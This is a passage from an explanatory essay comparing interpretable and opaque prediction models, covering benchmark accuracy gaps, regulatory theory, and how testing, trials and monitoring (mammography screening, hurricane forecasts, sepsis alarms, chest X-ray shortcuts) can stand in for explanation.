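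Refusing every opaque model would also do harm. In the screening example, it could leave up to 40 more illnesses undetected each year. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar argument about finance, where a ban could keep banks and insurers from managing risk as well as they might. The objections are stronger against the secrecy and looseness of the judgement than against the conditions themselves. Under Rudin's milder rule, organisations would report how accurate readable models were. A supervisor, a patients' group or a rival could then check the claimed benefit, which is the easiest part of the firm's case to exaggerate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also set no expiry date for a waiver. An expiry date would make the firm repeat the comparison with newer readable models, instead of relying for years on an advantage that may have disappeared.

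## How much performance an interpretable model gives up

Much of the dispute between Rudin and London is about how much worse the best readable model performs than the best opaque one. The gap depends heavily on the data. For tables of facts such as ages, debts and blood pressures, it is often small, although newer opaque models have widened it. For images, speech and free text, simple models usually perform so much worse that few people consider using them.

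### Recidivism and public policy

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, the commercial score used in American courts. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested it on the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County. COMPAS was correct for 65.4% of them, and a logistic regression using only age and number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%. Seminar slides from appliedAI, a German AI organisation, report that the short rule list from Rudin's group also matches or beats COMPAS, and that 2HELPS2B, a points score for seizure risk, is as accurate as the best existing methods.

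COMPAS is easy to match, since experts designed it by hand. Dressel and Farid provide better evidence with a more flexible, nonlinear model trained on seven factors, which was only 65.2% accurate. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so predicting no arrest for anyone would have been right about 55% of the time. None of the models did far better than that, probably because much of what leads to an arrest never appears in a court file.

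Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), looked for a performance gap in two other areas of public policy. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Because tutors and assessors could reach only a quarter of the cases, they also measured precision in the top quarter, which is the share of the model's highest-scoring 25% that did fail or did sell for at least $645,000.

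| | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Three of the four comparisons show almost no gap, but the fourth gap is large enough to matter. If assessors visited a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, those using the opaque model would visit roughly 380 more houses that belonged on the list. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this and picked the wrong readable model, because logistic regression had the best overall accuracy for houses but a decision tree had the best precision in the top quarter.

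### Whether people understand readable models better

Giving up accuracy for a readable model makes sense only if people understand it better than an opaque one. Bell and colleagues tested this with 336 people who worked in education or property. Each participant saw one opaque and one readable model, and was asked to predict each model's output for a particular student or house and name the model's most important factor. Everyone received an overview of each model and its most important factors. Participants also saw the readable model's formula or tree, and some saw SHAP values for the opaque model.

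Opaque and readable models showed no statistically significant difference on either task, and participants rated the readable models as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often named the factor at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

This is a reason not to assume that a model is understandable just because it belongs to a readable type, but it doesn't show that readable models have no advantage. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, did each task once per model, and didn't have to find a fault. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants misunderstood the question about the most important factor. The pneumonia researchers noticed the asthma rule because they knew medicine and had time to study the model, and a short survey cannot measure how often that happens.

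### Benchmarks on tabular data

Two or three datasets are too few to show how large the accuracy gap usually is. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports tests on nearly 100 datasets. For about 70% of them, a more explainable model could do the job without losing accuracy, which supports Rudin's advice to try a readable model first. For the other 30% or so, the organisation would have had to give up some accuracy.

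*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that uses more carefully built models, both interpretable and uninterpretable. It examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met its other standards, and ran 16 types of model on them. One type was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which developed from the additive models that Caruana's group applied to pneumonia. An EBM has a readable curve for each factor and sometimes for pairs of factors.

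The benchmark ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven. With each model tuned and several versions of it averaged, the best neural network scored 1569, the best gradient-boosted trees 1532, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. The neural network would therefore beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets.

Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin, so a model that always wins narrowly gets a high rating. The AUROCs for four of the datasets give a better idea of the margins.

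| Prediction | Linear model | EBM | Best single type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in truck components | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Hospital readmission of people with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Bank customers who will leave | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Approval of employees' access requests | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

For the bank, replacing a linear model with an EBM closes about nine-tenths of the gap. A deployer who tried only logistic regression would conclude that readability costs 0.101, when the real figure is about 0.010. The access requests are different. Every factor there is a category, such as a department or a manager, and the EBM does slightly worse than the linear model and much worse than CatBoost, a method designed for such data. Across all 51 datasets, the best model's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's. For an EBM with an AUROC of 0.85, that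 would mean an improvement to about 0.87. (A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than an average of several, scored 1236.)

The strongest new models are tabular foundation models. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies a table of past cases and the new cases, and the model predicts the missing outcomes without further training. This process produces no formula for the particular task that someone could read. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of these models with eight older types on 142 datasets. At least one foundation model beat every older type on half of the datasets and matched the best older type on another fifth. The foundation models fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tasks that required predictions about new groups, such as patients at a hospital absent from the training data. Several of the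 paper's authors work for Prior Labs, a company that develops such models.

Rankings from October 2026 put the newest foundation models further ahead. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* gives the leading one an Elo rating of 1503 on 19 datasets, compared with 554 for logistic regression. It also ranks logistic regression above XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, which is hard to reconcile with the result on TabArena's larger collection. The exact figures should therefore be treated with caution, though the direction is consistent. These foundation models did not exist when Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never needed an opaque model for a high-stakes problem. *Beyond IID* includes linear models but no EBMs, so the current performance gap between the best opaque models and the best interpretable ones is uncertain.

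### Images, speech and free text

Each column in a table already means something. A second of recorded speech may consist of 16,000 measurements of air pressure, none of which means anything alone. The same is true of the pixels in a photograph, so a short list of rules about individual pixels cannot recognise a tumour that might appear anywhere in the image at any size. The model has to build its own intermediate features, which neural networks do well.

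Researchers have tried to make those features readable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), from Rudin's group, describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as a particular species' wing. On a standard set of 200 species, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same base architecture. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that first predict concepts people have named, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and then use only those predictions to reach a conclusion. They graded knee X-rays about as well as a standard network but made somewhat more mistakes identifying birds.

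Both designs are only partly interpretable. A doctor can see that the model found bone spurs and correct it if there are none, but the part that detects them is still an ordinary neural network. A match between two wings doesn't show whether the network compared their colour, their shape or the lighting.

Interpretable models give up more performance when the task involves language. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were set to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly in computer code, they could trace the few connections that performed the task. Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions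 of nonzero connections, far fewer than in the models most people use.

Many organisations have tables that include text, such as a loan file with a caseworker's notes. *Beyond IID* handles such columns by having a language model turn each text into 32 numbers. People could read a points score built on those numbers but not understand it, because nobody could say what each number meant. For longer texts, an older technique based on how often terms occur generally led to more accurate predictions than the language model's numbers did.

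### Why a good simple model may exist

The Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one, helps explain why the gap is small for some tables and large for images. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They define the set by a tolerance θ, so that a model f belongs to it if

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

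The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models being considered that belong to this set. If the ratio is large and simple models are well spread among the complicated ones, at least one simple model is probably in the set. Suppose that 1% of all models are good enough and that 300 simple models are scattered randomly among them. The chance that none of the 300 is in the set is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only one model in a million is good enough, that chance rises to 99.97%.

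Chance in the outcomes tends to enlarge the Rashomon set. When luck decides much of whether someone is arrested again, no model can predict that part from the factors, and many different models end up about equally close to the best achievable accuracy. Computing the Rashomon ratio is difficult, but comparing different methods is easier and gives a clue to the set's size. If the set is large, quite different methods should perform about equally well, as they do on the Broward County data. Similar results do not prove that the set is large, but they make a search for a simple model more promising.

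The argument fails when good models are rare or when none of them is simple. Images have both problems, because a clear photograph leaves little uncertainty about what it shows and no short rule about pixels is nearly as accurate as the best models. The argument can also fail on tabular data when the outcome depends on many interacting factors, as may be the case with the access requests. The choice of θ also matters, because with a tolerance of one percentage point, a simple model in the set could still miss ten more patients per thousand than the best model.

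Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proves within a formal framework that for every simple classifier, some more complex one is both more accurate and fairer. The two results are compatible, though they appear to conflict, because an improvement can be too small to matter. But Agarwal's proof counts against the assumption that simplicity by itself makes a model fairer.

### A regulator who sees only part of the model

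A regulator must decide what to allow before knowing how much performance every firm would lose by using an interpretable model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use economic theory to ask when the regulator should ban complex models. In their main example, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment, and the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller differences between ethnic groups or better predictions in a recession. The regulator cannot take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a simple description, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables.

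The regulator can require the lender to use a simple model that it understands completely. Alternatively, it can allow any model whose description has the weights it wants. The lender then obeys on the described variables and does as it likes with everything else. Let L be the model the lender would prefer and R the one the regulator would prefer. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator if

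min E[(L − R − d)²] < min E[(R − s)²]

where E is the average over borrowers, d is any linear formula in the described variables and s is any simple model. The left side is the disagreement that the description cannot correct. The right side is what the regulator loses by forcing its own preferred model into a simple form. A ban is therefore inefficient when the two sides' aims differ in ways that are easy to describe and good predictions need complexity.

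The choice of description matters as much as the choice of model. Suppose a credit line secured on a house suggests a reliable borrower in good times but a risky one in a recession. A description that covers only past defaults lets the lender reward borrowers for the credit line. A description aimed at the disagreement would cover the credit line, even if past defaults explained more of the model's behaviour overall. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer, in contrast to an agnostic one, which summarises the model as well as possible on average.

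The test of the theory used the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. In the version of the test about ethnic groups, the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Majority's lead in approval rate | Mean squared error |
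|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, agnostic description | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 points | 0.103 |

The complex model with a targeted description was both more accurate and more equal than the simple one, but the simple model used only five variables, which makes it a weak comparison. In the same data, a logistic regression on all the variables had an error of 0.096, so nearly nine-tenths of the simple model's disadvantage came from discarding information and only about a tenth from not using boosted trees. However, nobody could keep that regression's 518 coefficients in mind. Blattner and colleagues found the same pattern with ten and twenty variables, but they did not try an EBM or a carefully built scorecard. If such a model came close to the boosted trees, the right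 side of the inequality would shrink, and the case for a ban would be stronger than it appears from their figures.

The theory also covers only one use of simplicity, which is to control the lender's behavior. It leaves out the value of simplicity to an applicant who wants to know the rules in advance or find a mistake in her file.

### Compliance as a third consideration

However accurate a model is, a bank can use it only if it complies with the rules. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people who worked with AI in finance, including developers, managers and executives. The interviewees ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained their rankings. Most treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before they considered anything else. Some ranked compliance low because they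 took it for granted. Once a system met both requirements, ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would use it.

One developer built a credit model from unconventional data, such as how often customers used cash machines, and it helped an Asian bank expand its credit card business by 40%. The business team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow his SHAP plots of the model, so he had to translate them into plain categories by hand. His bank operated under lighter rules, whereas two interviewees at a European bank said their supervisors did not allow black boxes for making decisions at all. That ban is stricter than the European Banking Authority's suggestion that developers justify complex models. A bank that believes black boxes are banned may never measure what a complex model could add.

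Evite and colleagues recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, mostly in Europe, and did not analyse the rankings statistically, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are. They do suggest that a deployer would do better to ask how far the readable model falls behind the best opaque model that the organisation could lawfully use and its staff would accept.

### How to measure the gap

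Published gaps range from nothing to several percentage points, so a deployer has to measure its own. The interpretable model should get the same data, tuning time and attention from specialists as the opaque one. It also helps to try several types, such as a points score, a rule list and an EBM, because the bank data show that comparing against a single weak model can mislead. Specialists should also check what the interpretable model has learned and correct it, though this may lower its test score. For example, a pneumonia model would predict past deaths less accurately without the misleading asthma pattern. If the opaque model still used that pattern, part of the measured gap would reflect a fault in the opaque model.

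The test data should resemble the cases the system will handle. *Beyond IID* describes two people with the same bank records. One wants to find past frauds that investigators missed, and can test a model on a random sample of old transactions. The other wants to stop future frauds, and must train the model on earlier transactions and test it on later ones. For the second task, a random sample would overstate the performance of models that had learned patterns specific to that period. A lender could train both models on loans made up to 2022, test them on loans from 2023, then move both dates forward a year and repeat. A hospital group planning to expand should instead test them on hospitals left entirely out of the training data.

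Even a test on later data covers only applicants whom the old system approved, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An opaque model might do well on the approved applicants and badly on everyone else. Approving a small random sample of borderline applicants would provide some of the missing evidence, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

The difference in performance needs a range as well as a single figure. Suppose a lender tests both models on 2,000 later loans, 300 of which ended in default, with each model set to refuse the same number. The opaque model refuses 25 defaulters that the readable one approves, and the readable one refuses 16 that the opaque one approves. The opaque model therefore refuses 9 more defaulters, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 22, so the readable model may be better. With 20,000 loans and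 the same proportions, the difference would be 90 and the interval about 50 to 130. If the cases come from a few hospitals or branches, the calculation should treat each hospital or branch as one unit, because cases from the same place tend to be similar and the interval would otherwise be too narrow.

Finally, the deployer should state the performance gain in terms of outcomes that matter to the decision-makers. Blattner and colleagues report that, in normal economic conditions, their unconstrained complex model approved 53% of applicants who went on to default and 90% of those who repaid. The five-variable model approved 63% and 88%. Among 10,000 applicants, 1,500 of whom would default, the complex model would make about 147 fewer bad loans and 123 more good ones. A manager can weigh those numbers against the cost of extra safeguards much more easily than a difference in mean squared error.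 A hospital could likewise count, for each group of patients, how many more deteriorating patients the complex model finds with the same number of alarms.

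## Whether testing can stand in for explanation

Durán and Jongsma would accept evidence of reliability in place of an explanation. That evidence, like a measured gain in accuracy, is only as trustworthy as the test behind it. Breast screening and hurricane forecasting come closest to providing such evidence. In other fields, models have passed their developers' tests and then done much worse at a new hospital.

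### A randomised trial of breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a procedure in which a commercial AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

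Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

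| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Few opaque models have evidence this strong. Women were randomly assigned to the procedures, so the groups should have differed little in other ways, and the comparison is valid regardless of which image features the system responds to.

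The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not much worse, with "much worse" set in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure passed, but narrowly. Per 100,000 women, that range runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to 32 more. Showing that a 12% reduction is real would take a far larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates a and b, each group needs roughly

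(1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

women. With rates of 0.00155 and 0.00176, that is about 590,000 per group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

The figures also leave it unclear how much patients benefited from the extra detections. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have harmed anyone. The European panel favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would give better evidence.

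MASAI tested the AI system together with radiologists, and every mammogram was seen by at least one of them. When the system highlighted an area, the radiologist could examine it herself without knowing how the system had picked it out. The trial gives no support for letting the system clear women on its own.

### Hurricane forecasts scored against every storm

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours, looking up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, describe the method. For a storm's path, or track, the error is the distance between the forecast position and the real one. Skill is the percentage improvement on a crude baseline:

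skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 400 nautical miles and the forecast misses by 120, the forecast has a skill of 70%. The baseline also shows whether a season's storms were easy to predict, so an easy season doesn't by itself raise a model's skill score.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model slightly beat the official hurricane track forecasts in the Atlantic at 12 to 72 hours ahead, and beat them in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. Its lead grew in 2026, and by 6 September its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

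Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required very fine detail about its core, but the model forecasts accurately from data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes how it does this as an open research question.

Scoring also exposed a fault in an AI model within a season. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a model that predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast in 2025 but had no skill at predicting intensity. In Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Lowry attributes this largely to coarse training data, from which the model learned to weaken hurricanes too quickly. Knowing about the training data was enough to explain the fault, so nobody had to trace the network's calculations. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity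 error to a third when its developers tested it on the 2025 storms.

Human specialists still write the official forecast, partly because average error doesn't measure a forecast's consistency, which matters to the public. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped erratically while the official forecast moved steadily east. A county deciding whether to evacuate may do better with a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours.

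Specialists would also like explanations. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says one disadvantage of AI systems is that forecasters constantly have to work out why a model gave its result, and that research on this may take a few more years. The centre tested the models and began using them without waiting for that research. Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the centre's own report for 2025 shows DeepMind's model ahead of the official forecast at several time ranges. Outsiders can therefore use the published scores to check the centre's claims about its own forecasts.

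### What makes a use testable

Breast screening and hurricane forecasting share several features that many other uses lack. Many American hospitals use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and comparing this use with the other two shows how much those features matter.

| | Hurricanes | Breast screening | Sepsis alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a correct answer | The storm's measured position and strength | A tissue diagnosis, now or within about two years | Disputed, with several definitions in use |
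| Time until the answer is known | Hours to five days | Days to two years | Hours to days |
| Can the prediction change the outcome? | No | Yes, but a biopsy still shows whether cancer is present | Yes, because staff may treat the patient early |
| Human comparison | The official forecast for the same storm | Two radiologists, with women assigned at random | Doctors' own suspicions, which are hard to time |
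| Stability | The physics stays the same, though the climate is warming | Fairly stable until clinics change scanners | Varies with the hospital, its patients and its routines |

The third row deserves the most attention. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on the forecast, but a sepsis alarm can change what happens to the patient. If a doctor responds to the alarm with antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alarm may have been false or it may have saved her. The same problem affects tools that predict harm to children, such as the one in Allegheny County. A caseworker who visits a family because of a high score may prevent the harm that would have confirmed the score.

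### A sepsis model that failed in other hands

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold studied, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The model also did poorly in two county emergency departments, where a random alarm would have had about the same specificity, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

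Part of the discrepancy came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order may give her no new information.

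This model was opaque because Epic had not published it. It was a penalised logistic regression, simple enough for experts to read. A clinician who saw antibiotics in the list of factors would probably have objected, so an explanation could have caught one of the faults. It would not have revealed the poor definition of sepsis in the data used to train and test the model, or how many patients the model would miss. Testing at each hospital before switching on the alarm would have caught the poor performance, whatever its cause.

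The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is harder to interpret than the first but works better. It uses gradient-boosted trees, like eCARTv5, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

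The new results vary widely from place to place. Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Among patients flagged at these settings, between 13% and 26% had sepsis.

Even on the same patients, a model can look excellent or mediocre depending on how its predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction made during the stay counts separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The first figure is the relevant one for a hospital that uses the score once, to put patients on a watch list, while a hospital that pages a nurse at every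 alert needs the second.

Wong, Currey and colleagues point out another weakness in their evidence. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can help produce the diagnosis it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small, but more data of the same kind would not remove the problem.

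### Chest X-rays and shortcut learning

A diagnostic model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) shows how well a shortcut can work. The paper describes a neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

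The network could tell the two institutions apart almost perfectly. Institution alone was highly predictive, since ranking the images by it, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Small differences, such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an image or the word "portable" in Rudin's example, can reveal where an image came from.

A held-out test could not reveal this fault because the test images came from the same two places as the training images. External validation did reveal it. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital would also have revealed it, with much less work, because knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help when all the images come from the same one. Heatmaps also highlighted the corners of the images, but a heatmap alone could not establish how much of the network's performance depended on those corners.

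*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) gives a stronger argument for explanation. During the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way and found AUROCs above 0.99 on held-out images, but much lower ones on images from other hospitals. Explanation methods suggested that the networks were using text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. The researchers then moved markers from one image to another, which changed the networks' predictions.

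DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation can also miss such faults. If both the old and new hospitals X-ray sicker patients lying down, a network that recognises the position will do well at both. It may then fail at a third hospital, or miss patients who are ill but can still stand. They conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a medical model reaches patients.

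That conclusion goes a little further than their evidence. The explanations led them to suspect the markers, and their experiment confirmed the suspicion. Someone who had already thought of the markers could have run the same experiment without any explanation. But a photograph contains thousands of possible shortcuts, too many to test them all, and even a rough explanation can help a developer decide which ones to test.

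### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about a model can come from conditions more or less like those in which people will use it. The main kinds are as follows, from least to most like actual use.

1. **Held-out test.** The developer keeps some past cases out of training and has the model predict them. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its data. It does not expose shortcuts or bad definitions that the training and test cases share.
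2. **External validation.** Researchers, ideally with no stake in the model, test it on cases from other places. This caught Epic's first sepsis model and the pneumonia network. The choice of cases still matters. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who had later developed interval cancers. As all of them had cancer, the results could not show how often the system would alarm healthy women.
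3. **Silent running.** The model makes predictions about live cases beside current practice, but nobody acts on them. The alarm therefore cannot influence the outcome, and problems with live data come to light. Epic's second model, for example, is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap. Silent running cannot show how staff will respond to the alarm.
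4. **Randomised trial.** Chance decides which patients, clinics or weeks get the model, and researchers compare the outcomes. A trial is the best way to find out whether people are better off. It is also slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time a supplier may be selling a different version.
5. **Monitoring after launch.** The deployer keeps comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as it uses the model, which is how it can notice distribution shift.

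Monitoring comes last because it covers real use over the longest time, but it gives weaker evidence of benefit than a trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines Germany's breast screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use the AI system. Differences in results between women screened with and without AI may therefore partly reflect the radiologists' choices.

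Monitoring is necessary even when the earlier kinds of evidence are strong. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alarms because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes a likely cause. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the share who set off an alarm rose from 9% to 21% across the hospitals studied. Staff could not have predicted this from a perfect trial in 2019 or from an explanation of the model, although an explanation might have helped them guess which of the new patients' readings were setting off the alarm.

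### What a simulated result permits

An organisation that sees a striking result early in this sequence may be tempted to skip the rest. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors discuss a case, ask for information and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. The Korean article *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet got 36% right, and doctors without them got 22%. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

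With 304 cases, the margin of error around 83% is about four percentage points, far less than the gap, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The problem is what the researchers compared. The doctors were generalists, but in hospitals specialists or teams usually handle such cases. The patients were written records, whereas real patients may forget a symptom, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for a result. Cases in a medical journal also tend to end in a firm diagnosis, so they are a poor guide to how often the system would send people with minor complaints for needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients.

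The result is still more than enough to justify a trial with real patients, and Microsoft has arranged one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It might also justify letting doctors consult the system about a patient whose illness they cannot diagnose, provided they confirm its suggestion before starting treatment. A blood test or biopsy can often confirm the suggestion, regardless of how the system reached it. The study does not justify letting the system discharge patients, because nobody might check on them once they are home.

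### How many cases rule out a rare failure

An impressive average can hide a rare failure that does great harm. Suppose a model has handled n cases without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, using the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

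(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a clean record over 300 cases shows, with 95% confidence, that failures happen in fewer than about 1% of cases, so they may still occur.

| Highest failure rate the deployer will accept | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

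A hospital that treats 3,000 relevant patients a year would need ten years without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Pooling records with other hospitals would be faster, if they all use the same version of the model. The count must start again after a major update, unless the deployer has good reason to think the old results still apply.

The rule applies separately to each group of people. If a test of 10,000 patients includes 60 who are pregnant, and the system does not fail on any of those 60, its failure rate for pregnant patients could still be about 5%, however low its overall failure rate is.

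What counts as one case also matters. A fault such as dependence on one type of scanner affects a whole hospital at once, so a million images from ten hospitals give only ten chances to discover it. If none of the ten has the fault, as many as 26% of all hospitals could still have it (with so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n). To bring that figure below 5%, 59 hospitals would have to be tested and found free of the fault. They should be chosen at random, not from the supplier's best customers.

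Finally, the rule counts only failures that somebody would recognise. For example, the pneumonia model's mistake about asthmatics would not have been counted as a failure, however many cases from the same hospitals were tested. A tester could have exposed the mistake even in an opaque model by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall, but only if she already had a reason to suspect asthma.

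## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of a model they cannot see into

Testing misses some faults, so most schemes for allowing opaque models also rely on a person to review the outputs. Researchers can measure how much protection this gives by planting errors in the outputs that reviewers see. In such experiments, people usually do better with a model than without one, but they miss many of its mistakes, and explanations have not reliably helped them notice.

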